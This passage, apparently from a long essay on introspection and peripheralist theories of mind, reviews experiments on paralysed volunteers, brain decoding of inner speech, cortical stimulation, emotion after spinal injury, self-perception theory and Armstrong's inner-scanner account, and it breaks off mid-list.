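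*An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* shows that the brain's electrical activity is far from replacing memory or the movement of an unparalysed forearm as evidence of awareness. Researchers recorded six volunteers while they were awake, awake but fully paralysed, and paralysed and deeply sedated. The proposed measures of awareness separated ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly. But one measure, based on how varied the signal is, classed every stretch of recording from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. The best measure made this mistake 7 per cent of the time.

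*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) gives several reasons to reject the idea that the mind fades when the muscles stop sending signals, which a peripheralist might infer from the misclassified recordings. Muscle blockers leave the other senses intact. Some of the high-frequency activity that disappears from the recording may have come from the head muscles. Awake volunteers also find it distressing to try to move and fail, which suggests that their minds are not fading. Anaesthetists once held a similar theory, and some used deep paralysis with only a light dose of anaesthetic.

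### Trying to move and trying to look

People can report how hard they are trying. They might know this because receptors in the muscles register the force, or the brain could keep track of its own commands. *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993) explains why weak limbs are an imperfect test. Tired or partly paralysed people describe great effort, which suggests that they sense the command, but their muscles still contract a little, which complete paralysis prevents.

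Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, studied three people who were totally paralysed and fully conscious. According to a passage quoted in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, all three felt strong effort when they tried to move a limb, as if it were immensely heavy. They also felt movement in the wrong direction, although no movement occurred. When they tried to bend their fingers, the fingers seemed to straighten slightly.

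The volunteers' skin and joints could still signal that the limb was at rest, and the conflict between this signal and the command to move may have produced the illusion. But the signal from the skin and joints was the same whether a volunteer was trying to bend a finger or doing nothing, so it cannot explain why the illusion occurred when the volunteer tried to move.

In *Visual experiences during paralysis*, six volunteers tried to move their eyes, which a drug had paralysed, and described the experience after recovering. In a dark room, they tried to look away from a small light, and four said that it moved in the direction they tried to look. Neither the light nor their eyes had moved, so the light's image stayed in the same place on the retina. The volunteers were describing what they saw, and trying to move their eyes had changed it even though the eye muscles did not respond.

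### Dogs that learned while paralysed

The mediating responses that psychologists in the 1950s placed between stimulus and word were supposed to carry learning from one situation to another. Richard Solomon and Lucille Turner tested in 1962 whether anything could do this without movement. Their dogs went through three stages:

1. The dogs learned, with their muscles working normally, to press a panel when a visual signal appeared, and so avoid an electric shock.
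2. The researchers paralysed them with curare and played two tones. A shock followed one tone but not the other.
3. After the dogs had recovered, the researchers played the tones again. The dogs pressed the panel at the tone that had preceded shocks and mostly ignored the other one.

The dogs had never pressed the panel at either tone before. They could not have practised even a slight movement in the second stage, yet the tones now controlled what they did. The second tone is an important control, because shocks can make an animal jumpy enough to react to any sound.

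The dogs therefore cannot have learned a movement of the skeletal muscles in the second stage, but they could have learned a change in heart rate, since curare does not stop the heart. The dangerous tone might have made the heart race, and feedback from the heart might later have prompted the dogs to press. Solomon and Turner disabled only the muscles, which are half of the output side of the periphery, and left the other half, the glands and internal organs, more or less intact.

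Dalton (1968) tried to train a brain event directly by rewarding deeply paralysed dogs for producing theta, a slow rhythm that had accompanied avoidance movements in dogs free to move. Dogs without earlier training readily produced more of it. The evidence was weaker for dogs that had already learned an avoidance response, and Dalton could not show that what they learned under paralysis affected their behaviour afterwards. His results also need some caution. In similar work in the 1960s, Neal Miller's laboratory reported that paralysed rats could learn to change their heart rate for a reward, but it later could not reproduce its findings.

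### Decoding silent speech

Brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine, let investigators look for the central event itself. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* describes an experiment in which four healthy volunteers moved one hand, then tried to move it after a drug had paralysed the forearm. Using signals from electrodes on the scalp, a computer program could tell attempts from rest about four times in five. It did about as well when trained only on real movements, so the brain activity involved in moving a hand evidently has much in common with that involved in trying to move a paralysed one.

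In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University did a similar experiment with words. Four people with severe paralysis from motor neurone disease or a stroke had electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that sends commands to the muscles. They imagined saying sentences, and a computer identified the words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74 per cent accuracy. Inner speech produced patterns like those of attempted speech, only weaker. In another task the participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The researchers could detect number words in the recordings, although nobody had told the participants to say the numbers to themselves.

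This comes as close as any experiment has to the case of the man counting stops. It also partly supports Watson, because silent counting did involve the brain's machinery for speech. Some participants could still make sounds and move their mouths, so the experiment alone does not exclude faint movements. It matters mainly because Kunz and her colleagues could identify the word before the participant had told anyone what it was, whereas Skinner admitted that an investigator usually has to infer a private event from the words it is meant to explain.

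If a computer can decode a pattern of brain activity, this shows that the information is present in a place that peripheralists had treated as a relay to the tongue, but not that the participant's brain uses the same pattern when he reports his thoughts.

### Signals sent directly to the cortex

Paralysing the muscles prevents movement but leaves sensory input intact, so testing the role of that input requires bypassing the sense organs. Robert Doty and Lester Rutledge did this in the 1959 study that Falk cites. They trained cats to flex a leg in response to a light or a sound, then stimulated the cortex electrically through implanted electrodes. Cats flexed the leg in response to this stimulation too, showing that the learned response had transferred to a stimulus that bypassed the eyes and ears.

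For Falk this looks like the missing evidence that stimulus generalisation can extend to central events, but the cats may have learned to lift a leg whenever anything sudden happened. They transferred the response almost uniformly between sounds and lights, which are not at all alike. A cat that had learned this would respond to a pulse in the cortex whether or not the pulse resembled the original light. The response shows resemblance only if it depends on how similar the two stimuli are, as pecking did when Guttman and Kalish changed the colour of the key.

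Ranulfo Romo and his colleagues met this requirement in 1998. Their monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and indicated whether the second was faster or slower than the first. People feel vibrations in the range used, 5 to 50 cycles a second, as a flutter. Once the monkeys were good at this task, the researchers sometimes replaced the second vibration with a train of electrical pulses to the part of the touch cortex that normally responds to that fingertip.

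Suppose the first vibration has 20 cycles a second. The correct answer is "faster" after 30 pulses a second and "slower" after 12. On the next trial the first vibration may have 35 cycles a second, and the correct answer after 30 pulses a second is then "slower". Because the same pulses require different answers on different trials, a monkey that had merely learned to react to something sudden would fail. To succeed, a monkey has to judge the effect of the pulses on the same scale as that of a vibration it felt on the skin. The monkeys did this about as accurately as they compared two real vibrations.

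The monkeys also did almost as well when the pulses came at irregular intervals with the same average rate. In 2000 the group replaced both vibrations with pulses, so that no vibration reached the finger, and the monkeys could still make the comparison.

A similar attempt worked less well. Overstreet, Hellman and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminability of Single and Multichannel Intracortical Microstimulation within Somatosensory Cortex*, asked a monkey to press a button when the stimulation moved to a different place in the touch cortex. With two electrodes, it did better than chance in only 7 of 22 sessions. Luck alone would produce about one such session, so the monkey could tell the places apart some of the time. But the electrodes were in new positions every day, and the researchers did not adjust the current for each position. Romo's monkeys only had to judge a rate, which may be easier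 to imitate with pulses than a place or a texture.

A monkey's correct button presses show that the pulses can replace a vibration in one task, but only a person could report whether the pulses feel like a vibration.

### Touch without contact

Awake patients have long reported sensations when surgeons stimulate their touch cortex. Overstreet and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Libet and others in which people described various sensations of touch and of the position of their limbs. More recent participants are people with paralysis, who received implants so that a robotic hand could one day give them a sense of touch.

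In *Tactile Edges and Motion via Patterned Microstimulation of the Human Cortex*, Valle, Alamari and colleagues (2024) first mapped where on the hand each electrode produced a feeling. When they simultaneously used electrodes that produced feelings along a line on the skin, the participants said, without prompting, that they felt an edge. Other combinations produced recognisable shapes. When the researchers used electrodes one after another, the participants felt something moving across the skin, and the researchers could control its direction and speed.

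These people had learned the word "edge" from objects such as tables and books. Nobody had taught them to use it for a pattern of current in the cortex, and nothing with an edge was touching them. We would expect them to use the word anyway if the current put the brain into a state like the one that real edges produce, and if generalisation does not require a stimulus at a sense organ. Only a few people have such implants, but a few cases are enough to test the claim that such generalisation is impossible.

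Michel Desmurget and colleagues found a similar result for movement in 2009, during brain operations on awake patients. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, patients said they wanted to move an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, some believed they had done so. Recordings from the muscles showed no activity. When the premotor cortex, further forward, was stimulated, limbs moved but the patients denied it. Muscle activity was thus neither necessary nor sufficient for these patients to report a movement.

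### Fear and anger after spinal injury

Emotion is a harder case because paralysis by curare or rocuronium leaves the heart, glands and guts working, and these are the organs that matter most to peripheral theories of emotion. The paralysed volunteers could be terrified, and one of Schuller's anaesthetists thought he was going to die. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's body. Walter Cannon replied that cats still behave emotionally after surgeons have removed the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds the heart and makes the skin sweat. This evidence is limited to behaviour, since cats cannot report whether they feel angry.

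A spinal cord injury cuts many of the nerves that control these organs and carry signals back from them, and higher injuries cut more of them. Hohmann (1966), a paraplegic psychologist, interviewed 25 men with such injuries, five at each of five levels of the cord, for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*. He asked each man to recall an emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it.

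| Level of injury, from neck downwards | Men reporting less fear | Men reporting less anger |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Upper thoracic | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Lower thoracic | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Lumbar | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sacral | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The loss was also greater in men injured higher up the spine. Four of the five men with neck injuries said their fear had decreased markedly, but none of those with lumbar or sacral injuries did. One man with a neck injury said he got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he felt little heat. A third said he was afraid before a hard examination, but without the tension, the shaking and the hollow feeling in his stomach.

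Although some feelings faded, all but two of the men reported becoming more sentimental, with tears or a lump in the throat at partings and films. This change did not depend on the level of the injury, and Hohmann suspected that mild depression might explain it.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated the study with 37 patients and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked about bodily signs, such as shaking hands, separately from thoughts and impulses, such as wanting to be comforted. Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frightening events, the average score for thoughts and impulses rose from 10.8 before the injury to 13.1 after it, while the average for bodily signs stayed at 7.6. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily signs, but their fear was not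 otherwise weaker. When the patients rated how five emotions had changed, most of the averages pointed towards stronger emotion, as did most of those for the 14 with neck injuries.

Bermond and colleagues thought Hohmann's questions had helped to produce his result. He asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury but only for a comparable one from after it. A man who picked the worst fright of his youth would probably find the later one weaker. Hohmann also expected to find a loss, and he conducted the interviews himself. He did so because some of his patients had earlier told an able-bodied interviewer that little had changed, and later admitted to Hohmann that they had misled him. But patients who trusted Hohmann may also have wanted to agree with him.

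The Dutch study showed how easily interviewers can influence patients' reports. At the end, the interviewers explained that most theories give feedback from the body a role in emotion, and about a fifth of the patients then changed their account of their own feelings. This casts doubt on Hohmann's interviews. It also casts doubt on Bermond's self-ratings, because patients who revise their account after one remark cannot have had a very firm memory of how strongly they felt things years before.

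Some of the patients also described emotional feelings in parts of the body where their injuries should have left them unable to feel anything. If these were phantom feelings, like those people have in amputated limbs, then the brain can produce even the bodily feelings of fear without a signal from the part of the body where the person feels them.

Later work has not settled the matter. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues that did not depend on old memories. People whose spinal cord was completely severed recognised emotions in faces normally, but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, note that such an injury only partly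 disrupts the exchange between emotion and body. The vagus nerve runs from the heart and gut to the brain outside the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. A patient who still feels strong fear may therefore have some of the feedback the theory requires.

The body may prolong a fear that the brain has started. Hohmann's patients with lumbar injuries said that their fear was probably as intense as before their injuries but passed sooner. One of them used to need two or three hours to calm down after nearly crashing his car, but now the fright ended as soon as he knew he was safe. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* describes experiments on mice that fit this idea. A frightened mouse freezes and breathes in a slow, regular rhythm, which its brain picks up. When researchers weakened this signal,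 the mice began to freeze as often as before but stopped sooner. The comparison is loose, since freezing is not a report and the patients were recalling events from years earlier.

The man facing the examination still says "I am afraid", and he is presumably not lying. He knows that he dreads the result, but he also notices that something is missing, so his old use of the word must have depended partly on the state of his stomach and muscles. "Afraid" seems to be under the control of several things, as Skinner thought "hungry" was, and some of them are peripheral.

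### Which replies are left

When a current in the brain produces a response, peripheralists usually answer that the current may have caused a small movement or a change in the skin, and that the subject may have responded to that. This objection applies to Doty and Rutledge's experiments on cats but not, as far as muscle recordings can show, to Desmurget's patients, who reported movements while their muscles were inactive. It is also weak against the reports of people who felt edges, since no movement a current might cause in a paralysed hand would press an edge against it.

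Another answer is that some organ was always left working, which is true of every experiment described here. Smith's heart, gut and glands still worked, and this is a serious gap in the evidence about feelings such as fear, but a minor one for thoughts. A person can tell whether he has counted to seven or to eight, and nobody has suggested how the heart or the stomach could account for this.

The 2012 review *Ideomotor silence* suggests that intentional thinking may die out in people who have been completely paralysed for years by motor neurone disease, because nothing they intend ever has an effect. Volunteers, by contrast, are paralysed for only minutes or hours after a lifetime of movement. If so, thought can continue for a time without movement, but not indefinitely. The review presents this as speculation with preliminary data. The disease can also damage the brain directly, which could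 also cause thinking to fail.

One man's case counts against the strong version. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2022 that a patient who could no longer move even his eyes reliably had learned to raise and lower the activity of cells in his motor cortex, guided by a tone. He used this to accept or reject letters one at a time. On many days he produced nothing readable, but on others he spelled out requests to his carers and messages to his family. He was reporting what he wanted while still paralysed, without using any muscle. The result calls for some caution because *PLoS Biology* had retracted an earlier paper on such patients by some of the same researchers, and nobody has yet repeated the result in a second patient. It also partly fits the review, because the man's intentions had begun to have effects again.

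The peripheralist's best remaining reply is that perhaps central events can control a report only after peripheral events have established that control. Everyone who described an edge had previously run a finger along one, and those who solved problems under curare had learned to talk when they could move their tongues.

A 2006 experiment by Ron Kupers and colleagues supports this. They used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex of blind people before and after a week of learning to recognise patterns through a device that tingles on the tongue. Before the training, the pulses produced no feeling in the tongue. Afterwards, some of the blind participants felt tingling there, while sighted people who had the same training did not. The training thus changed what some blind participants reported when the same region was stimulated. Falk can accept this, since he too explains the words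 by past learning. But the result does not support peripheralism, because it concerns how a brain event comes to control a report, while peripheralism is a claim about what controls the report when the person makes it.

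## The proposal that we infer our states from our own behaviour

A peripheralist can do without hidden movements by relying on behaviour everyone can see, as Skinner did with the diner who judges his hunger by how much he has eaten. If people learn about most of their states this way, they use the same evidence as an observer, and the brain needs no special way of detecting its own activity.

### Ryle and the evidence of one's own conduct

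Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked Descartes's division between an outer world and an inner one that only its owner can view. He argued that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others. A woman learns that a colleague is vain by noticing how he boasts and how he takes criticism, and she can discover her own vanity in the same way. If she knows herself better than she knows him, it is mainly because she has had more opportunities to observe herself.

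Ryle also thought people learn a great deal from unstudied talk, what they say without choosing their words for effect. A man who mutters "what a waste of time" in a meeting shows his neighbour that he is bored, and he may notice it himself only when he hears the words. Ryle added that people can also overhear their own silent remarks. The neighbour cannot hear those, so the speaker has evidence that the neighbour lacks, and Ryle did not explain how the speaker gets it.

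### Bem's self-perception theory

Between 1965 and 1972 Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into an experimental theory. In his best-known example, someone asks a man whether he likes brown bread, and he answers that he must, because he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer for the same reason. Skinner had argued that parents rely on public signs when they teach words for private events, and Bem added that children may learn to rely on those signs too.

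Bem thought that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem and McConnell, quoted in Greenwald 1975). A bad toothache is a strong cue, so the sufferer doesn't need to notice that he is holding his jaw, but a mild liking for brown bread may provide hardly any cue.

Observers also consider the circumstances. When an actor praises a soap in an advertisement, viewers do not conclude that he likes it, because they know someone is paying him. Bem proposed that people judge their own statements in the same way, and believe what they hear themselves say in circumstances where they normally tell the truth.

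He tested this with coloured lights. In a 1965 experiment, participants called cartoons funny or unfunny while one of two lights was on, and their later ratings moved further towards what they had said if the light was one they associated with telling the truth. A 1966 experiment used the same method to study false confessions:

1. Participants crossed out some of the words on a list.
2. They answered questions about themselves, truthfully when one light came on and falsely when the other did.
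3. The experimenter had them state that they had or had not crossed out particular words. Half the statements were false, and one of the lights was on each time.
4. After each statement they said what they remembered actually doing.

After ten false statements, participants made an average of 3.82 memory errors if the truth light had been on and 1.82 if the lie light had been on. They seemed to have come to believe their own false statements, but only those made under the light that normally accompanied the truth.

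Maslach (1970), in *The "Truth" About False Confessions*, repeated the experiment with 55 students at Stanford University. Bem's theory makes a second prediction, which is that people should doubt their own true statements when they make them under the lie light. Maslach found the opposite:

| Statement | Errors in ten, truth light | Errors in ten, lie light |
|---|---|---|
| False | 3.76 | 2.91 |
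| True | 3.04 | 2.49 |

Her participants remembered better under the lie light, whatever they had said. She suggested that the light made them more careful, because inventing a false answer takes more thought than giving a true one. Some volunteered that they relaxed when the truth light came on. Twenty per cent of participants showed the pattern Bem predicted, but 18 per cent showed its exact reverse, so the first result may have been due to chance. The students also became less confident as they made more errors, so they were confused about what they had done rather than convinced of something false.

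*Self-perception theory and credibility cueing* (Douglas, 1974) reported a result more favourable to Bem. Cues associated with truth and falsehood influenced what participants remembered when their memory of the task was weak, but not when it was strong, as Bem's condition requires. In a later experiment by Douglas, one live interviewer worked as such a cue and another did not. The effect may therefore be real but fragile. The 1966 experiment and its successors also tested memories of crossing out words, so they provide little evidence about how people report a current state.

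### Observers who heard only the story

Bem's most influential evidence came from reinterpreting Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's 1959 experiment. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then told the next person that the work was enjoyable. Those paid one dollar for the lie later rated the tasks more favourably than those paid twenty. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant state that arises when people's beliefs and actions conflict. In his view, one dollar, unlike twenty, was not a good reason to lie, so the students who received it felt uncomfortable and relieved the discomfort by coming to like the tasks.

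In 1967 Bem played other students a description of one participant's experience and asked them to guess his attitude on a scale from −5 to +5.

| | Told no lie | Lied for $1 | Lied for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original participants | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Bem's observers | −1.57 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers' guesses were lower than the original participants' ratings in every condition, but they too thought the student paid one dollar liked the tasks most. Because the observers had told no lie, they had no discomfort to relieve. They reasoned that a man who praises a task for one dollar probably means it. Bem concluded that the original participants could have reasoned in the same way about themselves.

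Critics objected that Bem's observers did not know what the participants had thought beforehand, and showed in 1968 that observers who did know made different guesses. Bem and McConnell answered in 1970 with an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Students whose opinions had shifted after they wrote an essay against their own view were asked what they had thought a week earlier. They said they had held their new opinion all along, whereas a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. If the participants no longer had access to their old opinions, it was reasonable not to tell the observers what those opinions were.

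This defends the comparison, but the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since two people can reach the same answer by different methods. The match between observers' and participants' answers also depends on what each group attends to. Observers who concentrated on the person gave answers like those of participants who were attending to themselves, while observers who concentrated on the situation gave answers like those of participants who were not attending to themselves (Wegner and Finstuen, 1977).

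### The pill experiment

Dissonance theory and Bem's theory both predicted these reports. Some psychologists tried to test between them by reminding people of their original opinion before having them write an essay against it. The reminder should reduce the change in opinion if people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, because it strengthens an internal cue, and increase it if the change relieves a felt conflict. Greenwald argued that neither theory was precise enough to make predictions that clearly contradicted the other's.

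Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for the discomfort instead. For *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), they gave 77 male first-year students a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. One group expected it to make them tense, another expected it to relax them, and the third expected no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own opinions. Some believed they were free to refuse, and others believed they had little choice. If freely writing the essay made a student tense but he blamed the pill, he would have no reason to change his opinion.

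The results were as dissonance theory predicted. On a 31-point scale of agreement with the essay, students who had written it freely averaged 9.1 if they expected no side effects from the pill, 3.4 if they expected tension and 13.4 if they expected to relax. Students with little choice averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 in all three groups. The free writers had all done the same thing under equally free conditions, so their behaviour alone cannot explain why their reports differed, and something they felt must have contributed.

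The students' feelings were also open to suggestion. According to JoVE, a video journal that demonstrates the experiment, students who expected the pill to make them tense said they felt more tense, and those who expected it to relax them said they felt calmer, regardless of how freely they had chosen to write. Free choice raised reported tension only among students who expected no side effects. An ambiguous bodily feeling therefore seems to need interpretation, much as Bem proposed, but the feeling still has to be there. It might come from a racing heart or sweating skin, so the experiment counts against the view that we infer our states from overt behaviour, but not against peripheralism in general.

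In 1977 Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are both right, but about different cases. People usually accept a range of positions around their own and reject those further away. The researchers had students write in favour of either a position slightly more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, or one just outside the range they accepted. Some of the students were told that the small booth they sat in might make them tense. This prevented attitude change among those who had defended a position they rejected, but not among those who had defended an acceptable one. The second group apparently had no discomfort to attribute to the booth, and may have inferred their view from the essay.

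More recent evidence raises doubts about the effect that both theories were meant to explain. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, whereas Zanna and Cooper had only about 13 students in each of their six groups. People who freely chose to write an essay against their own view did not change their attitude more than people who had little choice. Both theories had predicted that they would, since a compulsory statement creates less conflict and is poor evidence of what one thinks. Writing such an essay freely did change attitudes more than writing on a neutral topic. That difference is compatible with Bem's theory, but people may also have been persuaded by the arguments they thought of as they wrote.

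### Asking people why

Nisbett and Wilson extended the idea of inference to people's reports of what caused their behaviour. They found the effect of position on choice by accident, after failing to influence shoppers by changing the smell of the clothes. In one study, 52 people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and those who denied its influence usually gave the interviewer a worried glance. A larger study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns, showed a similar preference for items on the right.

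In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Most of the students still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

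Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by picking a cause that seems plausible. In one of their best studies, students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the readers reported. This shared error is stronger evidence of a shared method than Bem's matching ratings, because readers with direct access to the cause should not have made the same mistake as students who had not read the description.

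The stocking study is less conclusive. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have changed the choices of only some shoppers, in which case others were right to deny its influence. Nisbett and Wilson had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

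A claim about why one made a choice is a claim about what one would have done in different circumstances. A shopper choosing stockings cannot observe which pair she would have picked if they had been in a different order, however well she knows her own mind. Nisbett and Wilson did not extend their doubts to reports of current sensations. They borrowed an example from the psychologist George Miller to illustrate how someone can know the result of a mental process without knowing how it worked. A man asked for his mother's maiden name can give it at once, but if asked how he came up with it, he can say only that it came to him.

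Misleading evidence about people's current states often had little effect on what they reported when asked. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes, while playing sounds that were supposedly their own heartbeats. The beat quickened before electric shocks but not for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, as if they had inferred that they were not very frightened. But when asked how frightened of snakes they were, both groups gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson found this pattern in most of the comparable studies they reviewed. Bem's theory is supposed to explain people's reports, but whatever these participants inferred changed their behaviour without changing what they said about their fear.

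### Choices people did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found in 2005 that people may fail to notice when their choice has been switched. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked the participant to explain the choice.

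Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made, and some gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In a later study they found that people who had accepted a switched face tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. This supports Bem, because their beliefs about their past choice seem to have influenced their preference.

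These participants were looking at a photograph they believed they had chosen, so they may have been describing, perhaps accurately, what they liked about it at that moment. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants then noticed about 80 per cent of the switches. The interview may have improved their memory of the face as much as their access to the decision. In either case, the low detection rates depend partly on how researchers question participants.

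### Which reports should be accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. On their account, people can reliably report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, for example, few shoppers would have considered the position of the stockings while judging their quality.

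They distinguished three levels of report by how much work the speaker has to do:

1. The speaker says aloud something that is already in words. The man on the train who reports the number he has reached is doing this.
2. The speaker puts something else into words, such as the arrangement of an imagined kitchen.
3. The speaker has to select, explain or generalise, for example by giving reasons for a choice or describing how he usually solves such problems.

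Ericsson and Simon expected trouble mainly at the third level, and expected it to increase with delay. They also warned that practised processes become automatic and leave little to report. They did not ask investigators to take speakers at their word. Someone who merely agrees that he broke a problem into smaller parts may be guessing. But if he names the parts, and they fit the problem and other evidence of how he solved it, his answer is much harder to explain unless he remembers them.

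The theory risks becoming circular if investigators decide what someone attended to by checking whether the report was accurate. They can avoid this by using other evidence of attention, such as eye movements, or by predicting from the task what the person must keep in mind. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies to test another prediction, that speaking one's thoughts aloud does not alter them. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to people's performance, whereas having to explain themselves tended to improve it. This supports the distinction between the levels, although people may still report a thought inaccurately even if speaking does not alter it.

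### When there is no behaviour to go on

A woman sitting still on a park bench suddenly decides to phone her sister. If a friend asks at that moment what she is thinking, she can say, but the friend could not have guessed it from anything she has done. If it were her sister's birthday, she and her friend might both infer the intention from the date, but she would know about it just as well on any other day. If she phones later, the call will confirm what she had already said.

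The same is true of the man's silent counting and the woman's after-image. In each case the speaker reports something specific, such as a number or a colour, that an observer could not infer. Bem can reply that the internal cues in these cases are strong, so his condition is not met. That protects his theory, but some other theory must then explain these reports, which are the ones that made introspection puzzling.

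The philosopher Peter Carruthers has tried to extend inference to such cases. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have no direct access to their beliefs, desires and decisions, and must interpret themselves with the same mental capacity they use to interpret others. This capacity can draw on their inner speech, imagery and bodily feelings as well as their behaviour. When the woman hears "I'll phone Anna" in her head, she interprets the sentence as expressing a decision, much as she would if a friend said it aloud. She does this so quickly that she seems simply to know what she has decided.

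Carruthers cites the errors that Nisbett, Wilson and Johansson found as support for his view, because a mechanism that interprets evidence should go wrong when the evidence is misleading. One objection is that people seldom wonder what their own silent sentences mean. "She'll be late again" could be a prediction, a complaint or a line from a film, but the person who thinks it usually knows which. Carruthers can answer that the thinker knows the context, including what came to mind just before. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt's findings raise a harder objection. He asks people to describe what was in their minds when a beeper sounded, and some report a definite thought with no words or images. Carruthers suggests that they have interpreted themselves without noticing, but this is difficult to test if the only record of the moment is the report in dispute.

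Even if Carruthers is right about decisions, his theory does not make self-knowledge depend on public behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he claims that people know their own beliefs, desires and other attitudes in the way they know other people's, but he limits this claim to attitudes and accepts that people can introspect inner speech and visual imagery. So he needs another explanation of how the man on the train knows that the word in his head was "seven". A peripheralist could accept this theory only if inner speech and images were themselves small movements, and the experiments with paralysed volunteers make that hard to believe. The evidence for the speaker's inference can be entirely in the brain, and something in the brain has to register it before the inference can begin.

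## Reports produced by monitoring inside the brain

If most reports do not depend on the muscles or visible behaviour, a naturalist needs another mechanism that can detect a thought or an after-image and pass the result on to speech. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1968 that the brain monitors itself.

### Armstrong's inner scanner

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong agreed with the behaviourists that people understand mental states through behaviour, but he took these states to be causes of the behaviour. He described a mental state as "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, *Materialism, Then and Now*). Anger, for example, is whatever inner state tends to make a person shout and slam doors. Scientists can then find out what that state is, and Armstrong expected it to be a state of the brain.

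On this account, introspection is a further event in the same brain. The man's anger causes him to believe he is angry, much as a tree in front of him causes him to believe there is a tree. Armstrong called this a "self-scanning process in the brain". He insisted that the scanning is distinct from the state it detects, because a mental state can no more be aware of itself than a man can eat himself. Another process may scan the first, but the brain is finite, so the series must end with a process that is not itself scanned.

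Armstrong likened introspection more to feeling one's own body than to sight. People point their eyes at what they see, but they can feel that a knee is bent without pointing any organ at it. He also thought that introspection, like touch, can provide very abstract information. A man who feels something pressing on his back may know how hard it presses without knowing what it is. Similarly, he can learn through introspection that he is in a state that inclines him to shout, without learning that the state is a brain process. This description of his state is neutral in the same way as Smart's description of the after-image.

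Introspection can err because the anger and the belief about it are separate states, and the anger only causes the belief. The man may be angry without noticing it. Or he may be afraid, and his fear may cause him to believe that he is angry, just as a bush can make a walker believe that he sees a bear. C. B. Martin pointed out an apparent difference from perception. A round pond can look elliptical to someone who knows it is round, but people never seem to detect a state in themselves while disbelieving that they are in it. Armstrong replied that people learn to distrust their eyes because others can look at the same pond, whereas nobody else can check their introspection. He thought that if scientists knew enough about the brain, a man might say that he seemed to himself to be angry but knew that he was afraid.

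The scanner does not require language either. Armstrong thought that animals and young children probably notice their pains, although they cannot report them. He described three abilities that would show that a creature was aware of its own anger:

1. It does something when it is angry that it does not do otherwise, such as pressing a button that lights a red lamp. Angry behaviour itself does not count.
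2. It can tell angry behaviour from other behaviour, in itself and in others.
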